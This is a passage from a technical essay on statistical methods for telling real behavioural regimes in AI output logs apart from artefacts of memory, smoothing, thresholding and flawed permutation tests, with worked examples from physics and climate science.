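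The other fault comes from the Fourier transform, which treats a series as if its end joined its beginning. When the two ends differ, the surrogates acquire rapid fluctuations that the data never had. In one example, Schreiber and Schmitz fixed this by trimming a series of 1,500 values to a stretch of 1,350 whose ends matched. Short sessions in AI logs are harder to fix, because a session of 20 scores has too few values to trim. The method works better on one long series, such as a service's average score for each hour over several months.

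Randomising the phases of a series of binary labels (0s and 1s) produces fractions and negative numbers. If 10% of the entries in a log are flagged, putting the labels back by rank means flagging the highest tenth of a smooth random series, which destroys most of the persistence. If such a log had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25, the basic rank method, breaking ties at random, would produce surrogates with an autocorrelation of about 0.03. Compared with surrogates like these, almost any log with short memory would seem to contain something more than short memory.

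Formally, the widened null also requires a distortion that can be undone, and a label cannot be turned back into a score. Schreiber and Schmitz found no false rejections from coarsely rounded data when the surrogates took exactly the same values, but they warned that this might change. Using two labels is the coarsest rounding possible, so a Markov chain or a shuffle of the gaps is a safer choice for labelled data.

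### What a rejection meant in physics

Schreiber, in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, complains that the literature is full of papers that prematurely conclude a system must be deterministic because it is not linear. Countless processes fall between noise that follows linear rules and pure determinism, mixing the two, so ruling out one extreme does not establish the other.

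A linear process can cause a rejection if its properties change over time. In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer used a linear process to simulate a noisy oscillation with a period of about 10 steps. He then made its amplitude rise and fall by different amounts over a cycle of 250 steps. For each version, he compared a series of 8,192 values with 50 Fourier surrogates on a statistic meant to reveal chaos. The test did not reject the null for the unmodified process. It gave borderline results when the amplitude varied by 10% or 20%, and clearly rejected the null from 30% upwards, although a 30% variation was hardly visible in a plot. Varying the period by 15% also led to a clear rejection.

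All the processes in the study were linear, so none was chaotic. Each result came from a single simulated series because the computations were slow, but Timmer repeated the analysis on independent series and found no qualitative differences. Bradley and Kantz call the problem the "nonstationarity trap". The surrogates are stationary by construction, so any difference from the data may only reflect a change in the data's statistical properties over time.

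A single large event can make a test reject the null of a linear process even when the underlying dynamics are linear. Schreiber and Schmitz simulated a linear process and gave it one large kick near the end. The surrogates had the same autocorrelation as the original series, but they had many small spikes scattered throughout instead of one tall one, and the test rejected the null at the 1% level. One outage that sends a day's scores to zero could have the same effect when testing an AI log.

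Physicists looking for chaos wanted to exclude non-stationarity, but an analyst looking for regimes in a log wants to find changes in the distribution of outputs, so a test that is sensitive to them is useful. However, these tests respond to a gentle daily cycle as well as to a sudden failure. If the analyst already knows about the cycle, the null hypothesis should include it.

Schreiber and Schmitz blame many spurious claims on testing a result "against surrogates". They argue that one can only test a null hypothesis. Someone who tests a result against surrogates assumes that it is true unless random data show it too. The proper procedure is to start from the uninteresting explanation and give it up only when the data are incompatible with it. Suppose an analyst reports three behavioural states and adds that shuffled data did not show them. The analyst has rejected the hypothesis that outputs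 are independent and share one rate, but has not tested whether there are three states.

They add that a test is most informative when one would be willing to believe the null if the data did not contradict it. Their example is a Gaussian null for hormone concentration, which is known to be false before the test begins because a Gaussian process can take negative values and a concentration cannot. Rejecting this null adds no information, and failing to reject it gives no reason to believe it. For most deployed AI systems, a null of independence with one rate has much the same problem.

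### Regime shifts in the North Pacific

Climate scientists have argued over regimes in a setting similar to that of AI logs. The Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO) is an index of the main pattern of sea surface temperature in the North Pacific. It changed sign in 1976–77, and many researchers interpreted this as a shift between two stable climate states, with consequences for fisheries.

Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, generated random, independent series with the same frequency content as the PDO. These series are red noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Each value depends on earlier ones, but the statistics of the series never change. Other researchers had identified regime shifts using composite analysis, which combines many records. When Rudnick and Davis applied this method to the random series, they found shifts there too.

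Averaging unrelated series can produce a step at a chosen date if every series whose mean fell after that date is first turned upside down. With 100 series, each with ten yearly values before the date and ten after it, the average jumps by about 0.36 standard deviations at that date even if the series have no autocorrelation. If they are red noise with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6, it jumps by about 0.6. An analyst who lines up a hundred behaviour metrics on the date of a model update, and counts a change in either direction as support, will produce the same kind of step.

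Pierce (2001), in *Distinguishing coupled ocean–atmosphere interactions from background noise in the North Pacific*, explains that the ocean responds slowly to random weather, and that this response should include large, basin-wide changes that resemble regime shifts. Rodionov (2006), in *Use of prewhitening in climate regime shift detection*, likewise notes that red noise stays above or below its mean for long periods, which people easily mistake for regimes. He proposes estimating the memory (autocorrelation) in the series, subtracting its effect and looking for shifts in what remains. The estimate must be corrected because it is biased when the series is short.

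The red-noise result removed one piece of evidence for regimes, but it did not show that there are none. In *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006), Rudnick and Davis stress that they had shown a high rate of false positives and had not concluded whether true regimes exist.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "regime". Overland, Percival and Mofjeld (2006), in *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific*, distinguish two uses. In the formal sense, regimes are multiple stable states with rapid transitions between them. In the looser sense, a regime is a period of years whose average differs from that of its neighbours, and red noise routinely produces such periods. The 104-year PDO record was too short to distinguish red noise from an oscillator that jumps between two levels.

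Even if short memory and chance fully explain a week of worse answers, users still received those worse answers. But if the short-memory null is right, the rules producing the outputs did not change, so the operator has no fault from that week to find and can expect the scores to return to their average without a repair.

### When the null absorbs the regime

A flexible enough null can explain any log, including one with real regimes. Suppose the ten heavy sessions in the 400-output log had come one after another, as they would during a bad week. Shuffling flags within sessions would still give a p-value of 0.38, because it leaves every session's flags in that session. Shuffling the order of whole sessions would give a p-value of 0.00006, because only 11 of the 184,756 ways to arrange ten heavy and ten light sessions put all the heavy ones together.

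Smooth curves can absorb a regime in the same way. Suppose a log with a 10% flag rate contains a patch of 50 outputs with a 40% rate. A curve that averages over 50 outputs rises to 40% in the patch, so the null model already accounts for the extra flags. If it averages over 500, it rises only to 13%, and the patch's flag rate is still well above what the null model predicts.

Short memory is harder to distinguish from a real shift, because a shift also creates autocorrelation. Suppose scores have no memory but drop by two standard deviations of their noise halfway through the log. The estimated lag-1 autocorrelation will be about 0.5. If an analyst mistakes this for memory and subtracts it before looking for shifts, the drop shrinks from 2 standard deviations of the noise to 0.9. The analyst would still find the drop in a long log but might miss it in a short one. Estimating the memory from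 parts of the log far from the suspected shift reduces the problem.

Schreiber and Schmitz discuss the limiting case, in which the constraints are so tight that the surrogates are almost copies of the data. A test using these surrogates is still valid, in that it does not reject a true null too often. But it has little power to reject a false one, so a failure to reject is almost no evidence that the null is true.

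The null should include only what the analyst knows from a source other than the pattern under test. Session boundaries, task types, clock times and the dates of model updates all qualify because they are recorded separately from the scores. A curve fitted to the scores themselves is riskier, and its timescale must be clearly longer than that of the claimed regime. Lehnertz advises researchers to consider including further properties of their data in the null, which is sound as long as those properties don't themselves describe the regime being tested.

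The rest of the choice depends mostly on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an agent gets stuck in a careless mode during a conversation, the null should preserve differences between conversations, so the analyst should shuffle outputs within sessions. If the claim is that the service had a bad week, the analyst has to shuffle whole sessions, preferably among those with the same type of task. A claim of distinct states also requires rejecting a null with short memory, because short memory also produces long stretches of good and bad outputs.

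It helps to choose the nulls in advance and report every result. Comparing results, such as the 0.015 and 0.38 above, lets the analyst locate the source of the clustering, which would stay hidden if only the null that gave the preferred answer were reported. The analyst can also check a null by planting an artificial regime of the claimed size in surrogate logs and counting how often the test rejects the null. If it rarely does, the null is too flexible for that claim, the statistic is wrong, or the log is too short.

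## Running a permutation test on a log

Once the analyst has a null hypothesis under which certain reorderings of the log are equally probable, a permutation test turns it into a p-value. The method needs no formula for the distribution of the test statistic, so it works for the stay fraction, the longest run, or a statistic that nobody has used before. It has six steps:

1. Fix the test statistic and the direction that counts as extreme. For persistence, this could be a small number of switches.
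2. Decide which reorderings the null allows, such as any order at all, or any order within each session.
3. Pick one of these reorderings at random and apply it to the raw outputs.
4. Run the whole analysis on the reordered copy and record the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m copies. Count the copies whose statistic is at least as extreme as that of the real log, and call this number b.
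6. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

If 12 of 999 copies have as few switches as the real log or fewer, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

An analyst who checks whether the log has too few or too many switches before choosing which direction to test doubles the false positive rate. The simplest version of the test rejects the null if the real series has a more extreme value than every shuffled copy. With N copies, its false rejection rate is 1/(N + 1) for a one-sided test and 2/(N + 1) for a two-sided test, as Luo, Nakamura and Small explain in *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series*. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 copies if one-sided and 39 if two-sided.

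"The whole analysis" in step 4 includes any searching. If the analyst looks for the date on which the average score changed most and then tests the change at that date, each copy must go through the same search, because a shuffled log also has a date on which its average changed most. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) measured the effect of skipping this search. Thresholds calibrated for a change at one point fixed in advance gave false rejection rates between 4.2% and 5.7%. The same thresholds gave rates between 30% and 51% when applied to the largest change found anywhere in the same sequences. Smoothing and thresholding also belong in step 4, so the analyst shuffles the raw scores before doing either.

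### A log of ten outputs by hand

Suppose a log has four flagged outputs followed by six unflagged ones:

1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

The statistic is the number of adjacent pairs in which both outputs are flagged, which is 3 here. If the null allows any order, there are 210 ways to place four flags among ten positions, few enough to count them all instead of sampling.

| Adjacent flagged pairs | Arrangements | p-value for a log with this many pairs |
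|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 105 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 35 | 1 |

Seven arrangements, including the real log, have three adjacent flagged pairs, one for each position where a block of four flags can start. The p-value is therefore 7/210, or 0.033.

Suppose the log consists of two sessions of five outputs, 1 1 1 1 0 and 0 0 0 0 0. If the null gives each session its own flag rate, the analyst may shuffle only within sessions. The second session has only one arrangement. The first has five, one for each position of its single unflagged output, and two of these keep the four flags together. The p-value is therefore 2/5, or 0.40. This is the smallest p-value possible with these session totals, because three adjacent flagged pairs is the maximum.

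The two results don't conflict. Under the first null, all four flags fall in the same session in 10 of the 210 arrangements, a probability of 0.048. The log is almost as unusual for having one bad session as for having its flags in a row, and ten outputs are too few to separate the two explanations. Before running a restricted test, the analyst should work out the smallest p-value it can produce. If that is above 0.05, the test cannot reject the null at that level whatever the data, and drawing more random copies does not help.

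### Why the p-value is exact

Under the null hypothesis, the real log and its m shuffled copies are all draws from the same set of equally probable arrangements. The real log's statistic is therefore equally likely to take any rank among the 1 + m values. It is among the k most extreme with probability k/(1 + m), or less if there are ties. This holds for logs of any length and any distribution of scores.

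When a log has only two labels, many permutations give the same test statistic, which makes the test conservative. In the ten-output log, a test at the 5% level rejects only when all four flags are adjacent, so its actual false-positive rate is 3.3%. The next possible p-value is 0.33. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) describes how to restore the rate to exactly 5% by rejecting borderline results at random with a suitable probability. Two analysts with the same data can then reach different conclusions, so most people prefer the conservative version.

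Ritzwoller and Romano proved that, for sequences of two labels, any test of independence with a constant flag rate must be a permutation test if it rejects a true null exactly 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. They also simulated tests that use a standard normal approximation instead. For 100 fair coin flips, they compared the success rate after three successes in a row with the rate after three failures in a row. A nominal 5% test rejected only 2% of the time, and only 1% with streaks of four. This shortfall occurs because streak statistics are biased downward, and a permutation test avoids it. Subtracting the average of the statistic across shuffled copies from its observed value also gives an estimate of the effect that is unbiased under the null.

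Computing the p-value as b/m instead of (1 + b)/(1 + m) makes false positives too common, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Many analysts use b/m because they take the share of extreme copies as an estimate of the p-value. With b/m, the actual false-positive rate at threshold α is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 copies and a 5% threshold, that is 2/21, or 9.5%.

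With 1,000 copies, the error is negligible at the 5% threshold but not at the stricter thresholds needed for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth describe testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero from b/m, and a zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. An analyst who tests every session in a large log will have the same problem. Counting the real log as one of the arrangements prevents this, because the p-value is then at least 1/(1 + m).

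With the corrected formula, using too few copies only reduces the test's power, but a strict threshold requires many. An analyst who tests 1,000 sessions and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive can use a threshold of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, for each session. A p-value that low requires at least 19,999 copies per session. With fewer copies, the p-value also depends more on the random draws. If the full set of arrangements would give a p-value of 0.05, estimates from 999 copies have a standard deviation of about 0.007, and estimates from 9,999 copies have one of about 0.002.

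Hemerik and Goeman add a condition missing from Phipson and Smyth's proof. The allowed reorderings must form a group in the mathematical sense, which means that leaving the log unchanged counts as a reordering, every reordering can be undone by another allowed one, and doing two in succession is equivalent to a single allowed one. The reorderings then produce the same set of arrangements whichever arrangement was the real log. The set of all reorderings within sessions meets this condition. Discarding shuffles because they look too much like the original log breaks the condition, and the test may then reject the null hypothesis far too often.

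### Four kinds of reordering

The choice of reordering determines the question that the test answers.

| Reordering | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any order | Does the order of the outputs matter at all? | Differences between sessions or task types lead to rejection |
| Within sessions or task types | Does order matter within these groups? | A rate that changes within groups leads to rejection, and small groups allow few arrangements |
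| Blocks of consecutive outputs | Is there structure on a scale longer than a block? | Memory across block boundaries leads to false rejections, and long blocks leave few arrangements |
| Shifting one series against another | Are the two series related? | Trends lead to false rejections, and short series allow few shifts |

Unrestricted shuffling is suitable for a controlled evaluation where every prompt comes from the same pool and each output starts from a fresh context, but it is rarely suitable for the log of a deployed system.

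A permutation test that shuffles within sessions uses less information than the number of outputs suggests. If the statistic is the number of adjacent flagged pairs, a session with fewer than two flags contributes nothing, because every reordering gives zero. With a 10% flag rate and independent outputs, only 8% of sessions with five outputs have two or more flags, compared with 61% of sessions with 20. A log of many short sessions can therefore contain many outputs but little evidence about persistence within sessions. Other statistics, such as the flag rate after a streak, are undefined for sessions without a streak. The analyst then averages over the sessions where the statistic is defined, and must identify those sessions again in each shuffled copy.

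### Shuffling blocks

An analyst may accept that neighbouring outputs resemble one another and want to know whether the log also contains a longer regime. Shuffling single outputs destroys this short-range dependence along with any longer pattern. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) shows that a change-point test based on such shuffling rejects too often when a sequence is autocorrelated but nothing has changed. The paper proposes shuffling blocks of consecutive observations instead, treating the sequence as a circle whose end joins its beginning.

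*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* measured how much block length matters. The researchers simulated series of 120 observations with short memory and tested each for a change in the mean at an unknown point, using 199 shuffles. They repeated the test on series whose second half they had raised by 0.85.

| What the test shuffled | Rejections with no change (target 5%) | Rejections with a real change |
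|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

The 94.8% in the first row is not useful, because the same test rejects about half of all series in which nothing changed. Longer blocks bring the false rejections down to the target, but the test then misses most real changes. With blocks of 20, there are only six blocks to rearrange. The right length depends on how long the memory lasts, so these figures are not a reason to use 15 or 20 for other logs.

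Block shuffling is exact only if the blocks are exchangeable. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how variables depend on each other, specifies that if a few outputs are left over after the last full block and stay in place, the blocks must be exchangeable together with that remainder. Even if memory lasts only a few outputs, the blocks are not exchangeable, because the end of one block still resembles the start of the next and shuffling separates them. The paper's proof also does not cover a block length chosen from the same data, which is how most analysts would choose it.

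AI logs have an advantage here because sessions are natural blocks. If each conversation starts with an empty context, memory within one conversation cannot carry over directly into the next. Shuffling whole sessions then preserves everything inside them and tests whether their order matters. However, sessions are not exchangeable if one user opens several in a row, or if an agent carries notes from one to the next. In the first case, treating each user's sessions as one block is safer, although it leaves fewer blocks.

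The test needs a statistic that can change substantially when the blocks are shuffled. In a log of 1,000 outputs, shuffling blocks of 20 separates at most 49 of the 999 adjacent pairs, so the total number of switches between flagged and unflagged outputs hardly changes. The spread of flag counts across the blocks doesn't change at all. A better choice is the largest difference in flag rate between the outputs before and after any point in the log.

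### Shifting one series against another

Shifting a log in time is useful for testing whether two persistent series are related, but it can't show whether a single log is persistent, because the shift leaves nearly all of the log's persistence intact. Suppose an analyst suspects that an agent makes careless tool calls when the server is slow. Careless calls and server slowdowns both come in stretches, so a few long stretches can easily overlap by chance.

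Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated binary series, each 300 steps long, that jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 at every step. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for association in a two-by-two table, still usually gave a significant result, because it treats the 300 steps as independent observations.

Harris's test takes the middle part of one series and slides it along the other, up to N steps in each direction. If the series are unrelated, the true alignment should not stand out. Harris proved that when the true alignment shows the strongest association, 1/(N + 1) is a valid p-value, provided the series being shifted is stationary. With N = 19, that is 0.05. Using 1/39 instead, because there are 39 alignments, can reject a true null twice as often as it should. With the valid p-value, the test wrongly rejected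 independence in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs. It found the connection in 869 of 1,000 pairs that also jumped together to a shared random state from time to time.

A circular shift moves the outputs that fall off the end of a series back to its beginning. This uses all the data but, like the Fourier method, joins the two ends of the series, so if flag rates have risen over the year, it creates a jump that is not in the real log. As *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) points out, the test is exact only if the null distribution stays the same under every circular shift, which is a stronger requirement than stationarity. A series of L values has only L circular shifts, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/L, which is 0.033 for 30 daily averages.

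Sometimes the question is about a single moment, such as whether refusals spiking in two deployments at the same hour is a coincidence. Physicists face the same problem when two gravitational-wave detectors respond together. In *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) studied a test that compares the joint signal at that moment with the joint signal from every mismatched pair of times. If both series are stationary and unrelated, the false-positive rate for a moment in the middle of the record is at most about four times the nominal level, however strong the persistence within each series. In their simulations, the rate in the middle was close to nominal.

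That guarantee does not hold near the end of the record unless the memory in each series fades quickly. In simulations with slow-fading memory, the test produced far too many false positives at the final time point. Operators mostly ask about what happened today, which is at the end of the record, so it helps to wait for more data after the event before running the test.

### Uncorrelated outputs that are not independent

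A shuffle tests whether outputs are exchangeable, but analysts who use the lag-1 autocorrelation as their statistic usually report a different claim, that each output resembles the one before. Romano and Tirlea (2020) show in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* that the test can give badly wrong results for this second claim.

Suppose two agents take turns writing to one log, and each agent's score depends on its own previous score. Neighbouring entries come from different agents and are unrelated, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, but entries two steps apart are correlated. Romano and Tirlea simulated series with this structure and a correlation of 0.5 at lag 2. With 1,000 values, a one-sided 5% permutation test on the lag-1 autocorrelation rejected the null hypothesis in 16.6% of cases. The standard deviation of the estimated autocorrelation is about 1.7 times as large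 in these series as in their shuffled copies, so large values are more common than in the copies.

The outputs in this example are dependent, so it is correct to reject independence but wrong to conclude that neighbouring outputs resemble each other. Romano and Tirlea also show that the test can give the wrong sign for the autocorrelation. In extreme cases, a two-sided test would indicate positive autocorrelation almost half the time when the true value is slightly negative.

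Their remedy is to divide the autocorrelation by an estimate of its own standard error, which statisticians call studentising. The standard error has to allow for dependence between outputs. Let yₜ = (xₜ − μ)(xₜ₊₁ − μ) be the product of two neighbouring deviations from the mean μ, and let σ² be the variance of the scores. When the true lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, the variance of √n·r₁ in a long series is

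γ² = [Var(yₜ) + 2 Σ Cov(yₜ, yₜ₊ⱼ)] / σ⁴

where the sum runs over all lags j from 1 upwards. For independent outputs, γ² is 1. The analyst estimates γ from the log, using a limited number of lags (11 for 1,000 outputs in Romano and Tirlea's simulations), and uses √n·r₁/γ as the test statistic. The complete formula has further terms for when the autocorrelation is not zero.

The analyst recomputes the standard error in every shuffled copy. Shuffling breaks the dependence, so γ is close to 1 in the copies, while in the real log it reflects the actual variability. When the lag-1 autocorrelation is zero, the statistic then has approximately a standard normal distribution in both the real log and the copies, so the comparison is fair. The test remains exact if the outputs are independent.

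In the simulations with alternating series, studentising reduced false rejections from 16.6% to 4.8%. In a harder case, each value was a product of random numbers, some of them shared with neighbouring values, so values up to three steps apart were dependent but uncorrelated. With 1,000 values, the plain test rejected 33.6% of the time and the studentised test 5.7%. With 100 values, the studentised test still rejected 7.1% of the time. In short series the estimate of γ² can be negative, and the researchers had to replace it with a tiny positive number. Studentising is therefore better suited to a long log than to sessions of 20 outputs.

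*Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) extends the approach to regression, which could test whether scores depend on context length. According to the paper, series whose properties change over time can cause problems for permutation tests, so studentising does not remove the need to allow for trends.

### How much data the test needs

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null when a given real effect is present. For scores with one step of memory and a small lag-1 autocorrelation ρ, Romano and Tirlea derived the power of the one-sided studentised test in long series:

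power = 1 − Φ(z − √n·ρ)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. Power reaches 80% when √n·ρ exceeds z by 0.84, so √n·ρ must be about 2.49, which gives n ≈ 6.2/ρ². No other one-sided test has more power in this setting when the series is long and the effect is small.

The flag rates in the table assume that 10% of outputs are flagged.

| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Adjacent pairs needed | Flag rate after a flagged output | Flag rate after an unflagged output |
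|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 155 | 28% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 620 | 19% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 2,470 | 14.5% | 9.5% |

Halving the effect quadruples the data required. Detecting hidden states this way can take an especially large amount of data. For the occasionally hot basketball player described earlier, whose lag-1 autocorrelation is at most 0.014, it would take more than 31,000 shots.

Short sessions need more pairs than the table lists, because shuffling within a session uses up some information on the session's own average. For normally distributed scores and weak persistence, a pair in a session of length L counts as ((L − 2)/L)² of a pair in one long series, which is 81% for sessions of 20. Detecting an autocorrelation of 0.1 then takes about 40 sessions of 20, instead of the 33 that would supply 620 pairs. For sessions of 10, it takes about 107 instead of 69.

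The formula is also too optimistic for rare behaviours. Suppose 1% of 620 outputs are flagged and the autocorrelation is 0.1. The log will have about six flags, and fewer than half of such logs will contain even one adjacent flagged pair, so the test cannot reach 80% power. For rare flags, and for regimes consisting of a single bad patch, the analyst should estimate power by simulating many logs that contain the effect and running the entire permutation test on each.

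### Reporting a result that is not significant

A non-significant result may only mean the log was too short, so the analyst should report the smallest effect the test had a good chance of detecting. For a long series, this is a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 2.49/√n at 80% power. For 50 sessions of 20 scores, it is 0.09 after the correction for short sessions. A useful report would read: "We found no significant persistence within sessions (p = 0.30, one-sided, 9,999 within-session shuffles). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.09."

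The effect size in a power calculation has to come from the design of the test or from what would matter to the operator. Some analysts use the autocorrelation they observed instead, but this adds no information because the resulting power is only the p-value in another form. For example, an observed effect exactly at the 5% threshold always gives a power of 50%.

A confidence interval is more informative because it uses the data as well as the design. If the estimated autocorrelation in the 50 sessions is 0.02 after bias correction, with a standard error of 0.036, the upper 95% limit is about 0.08. An operator who would act only on an autocorrelation of 0.2 can treat the question as settled, but one who cares about 0.05 needs a longer log. For labels or streak statistics, Ritzwoller and Romano recommend computing the interval with a block bootstrap, which builds artificial series by drawing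 blocks of the real one with replacement.

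## How cutting scores into categories creates false regimes

Most of the tests so far take the labels in a log as given, but in many logs an analyst made the labels from a continuous score by setting a threshold, sorting the scores into bins or running a clustering algorithm. This step, called discretisation, can turn a score that wanders around a single average into blocks that look like separate states.

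### What a cut at the median does

Suppose a model judge scores the quality of each output. The scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and neighbouring scores have a correlation of r. The analyst labels scores above the median "good" and the rest "bad". Two neighbouring outputs then carry the same label with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, suppose the scores are measured in standard deviations from their median. The second score equals r times the first plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. If we plot the first score on one axis and the noise on the other, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Each label depends on which side of its own line through the centre the point falls, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos(r). The labels differ in the two opposite wedges of this angle, which together make up arccos(r)/π of the circle.

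That share is the probability of a switch, and the mean run length is one divided by it. In *Number of Sign Changes*, Finch (2019) gives the expected number of switches among n scores as (n − 1)arccos(r)/π and credits the result to Rice (1945).

| Correlation between neighbouring scores | Chance that neighbouring labels agree | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
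| 0.7 | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 22 |

If consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.9 and are labelled good or bad by a cut at the median, good and bad stretches last seven outputs on average, and a log of 1,000 outputs typically contains several stretches of 30 or more. But the process has no states, since each score is the previous one pulled slightly towards the average, plus noise. A test that rejects independence is correct, because the labels do persist. The cut adds the boundary, which makes two outputs just either side of the median look as different as the best and the worst in the log.

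A cut can also make short memory look longer than it is. *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds* (2022), an engineering paper on signals recorded only as plus or minus, states the rule for every lag. If scores k steps apart have correlation rₖ, their labels have correlation (2/π)arcsin(rₖ). Engineers often call this the arcsine law or Van Vleck's formula, according to *A Class of Random Binary Waveforms With Impulse-Like Autocorrelation* (2020). For an autoregressive score with one step of memory and r = 0.9, it gives these values:

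| Lag | Scores | Labels after a median cut | First-order Markov chain with the same lag-1 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

An analyst who tests these labels against a first-order chain will reject the chain if the log is long enough, and may conclude that there is a lasting hidden state. But the scores have only one step of memory, and the labels seem to have more because they hide how far each score is from the median. Just after a switch, the score is usually close to the median and can easily cross back. Finch's formulas for three consecutive scores show that a label that has just switched stays the same at the next output 69% of the time, while one that has already lasted two outputs does so 88% of the time. The system therefore seems less likely to leave a state the longer it has been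 there.

Cutting scores at the median can create false regimes, but it doesn't create long memory in the strict statistical sense, which requires autocorrelations to fade so slowly that their sum over all lags is infinite. At long lags, the label correlations are about 2/π times those of the scores, so they fade at the same rate. *The effect of round-off error on long memory processes* (2011) shows that keeping only the sign of a Gaussian series with long memory leaves its Hurst exponent, a measure of how slowly the correlations fade, unchanged.

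Cutting also wastes data. If the scores have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.1, the labels have one of only 0.064. By the power formula in the previous section, detecting this persistence takes about 1,520 adjacent pairs of labels, compared with 620 pairs of scores. Cutting the scores therefore makes an analyst more likely to miss weak persistence, as well as to mistake strong persistence for states.

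### Smoothing makes phases out of noise

False regimes can appear even when the scores have no memory. Many dashboards plot the average of the last ten scores because single scores are noisy. Neighbouring averages share nine of their ten scores, so their correlation is 0.9 even if the scores are independent. An analyst who labels each average as above or below the median will find "phases" that last about seven steps.

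*Signum Function Method for Generation of Correlated Dichotomic Chains* (2007), a physics paper, deliberately produces correlated two-valued sequences by smoothing independent Gaussian noise and keeping only the sign. Economists have had a similar warning since 1927, when Slutsky published a paper on how summing random causes can produce cyclic processes.

If independent scores are averaged over a moving window of w scores, neighbouring averages have a correlation of 1 − 1/w, and the mean phase length is about 2.2√w steps. That is about 7 steps for a window of 10, 16 for a window of 50 and 22 for a window of 100. If the phases in a log lengthen in this way when the analyst widens the window, the window is probably producing them. An exponentially weighted average that gives the newest score a weight of 10% has the same correlation between neighbouring averages as a 10-score window, 0.9, so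 its phases also last about 7 steps on average.

This is why a permutation test has to shuffle the raw scores before smoothing them. Suppose a log has 1,000 independent scores. They give 991 ten-score averages, and the labels made from these averages switch about 142 times. If the analyst shuffles the labels, the shuffled copies have about 495 switches, with a standard deviation of 16. The real log is more than 20 standard deviations below that, so the test will falsely reject practically every time. If the analyst instead shuffles the raw scores, then smooths and cuts each copy, the copies also have about 142 switches, and a 5% test rejects no more than 5% of the time.

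Averages over non-overlapping windows avoid this artefact because they share no scores, but they leave fewer data points, 100 instead of 991 here.

Smoothing can also be part of a model fit, where it is harder to notice. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) reconstructed a curve of the gap between a model's competence and the alignment pressure on it over the turns of a session. A penalty setting controls how much the curve may vary. The paper reports as a finding that the curve is smooth from turn to turn, with little noise. Such a penalty would tend to produce a smooth curve for any session, so the smoothness is not evidence about the model. A more interesting finding is that the curve rises in the stretches with refusals. Refitting the curve with the turns in shuffled order would show how large a rise the procedure finds by chance.

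### Clusters, bins and grades

The clustering algorithm k-means returns however many groups the analyst requests. For a large sample from a normal distribution, which has one peak and no clusters, the best two groups account for 64% of the variance in the scores, the best three for 81% and the best four for 88%. These figures look like good fits. The two-group solution splits the scores at their mean, which for a normal distribution is also the median. If the correlation between consecutive scores is 0.9, the two "clusters" therefore alternate in blocks that average about seven scores.

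Choosing a threshold after seeing the data causes related problems. *Semantic Lenia* (2026) sorted 779 trajectories of generated text into regimes, including one in which the text collapses into repetition. The paper used a decision tree to set the cut-off for this regime at the value that best separated repetitive text from ordinary language, which was a variance of 10 in a measure of how predictable the text is. A decision tree finds a best cut-off in almost any data, so finding one doesn't show that the regime is distinct. Endless repetition could plausibly be a distinct state, but the evidence would be many trajectories with a variance well below 10, many well above, and few in between.

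Pass/fail grading also applies a threshold, which can make a slow decline look like a collapse. Suppose an agent's task has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures at different steps are independent. If the success rate per step slips from 98% to 90% over a month, the share of tasks the agent completes falls from 82% to 35%.

Model judges often score on a coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5. Suppose a judge's scores are rounded to the nearest whole number, and their average before rounding rises slowly from 3.3 to 3.7. If the unrounded scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the share of 4s jumps from 2% to 98%, and the log seems to switch from one state to another. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the average of the rounded scores also rises slowly from 3.3 to 3.7. Coarse scales are therefore most misleading when a judge is very consistent, which analysts usually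 take as a sign of quality.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued at length about whether a metric can create a sudden change. They were comparing models of different sizes rather than tracking changes over time, but the mathematics is the same. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which performance stays near random until models reach a critical scale, then rises well above random, and also called this a phase transition.

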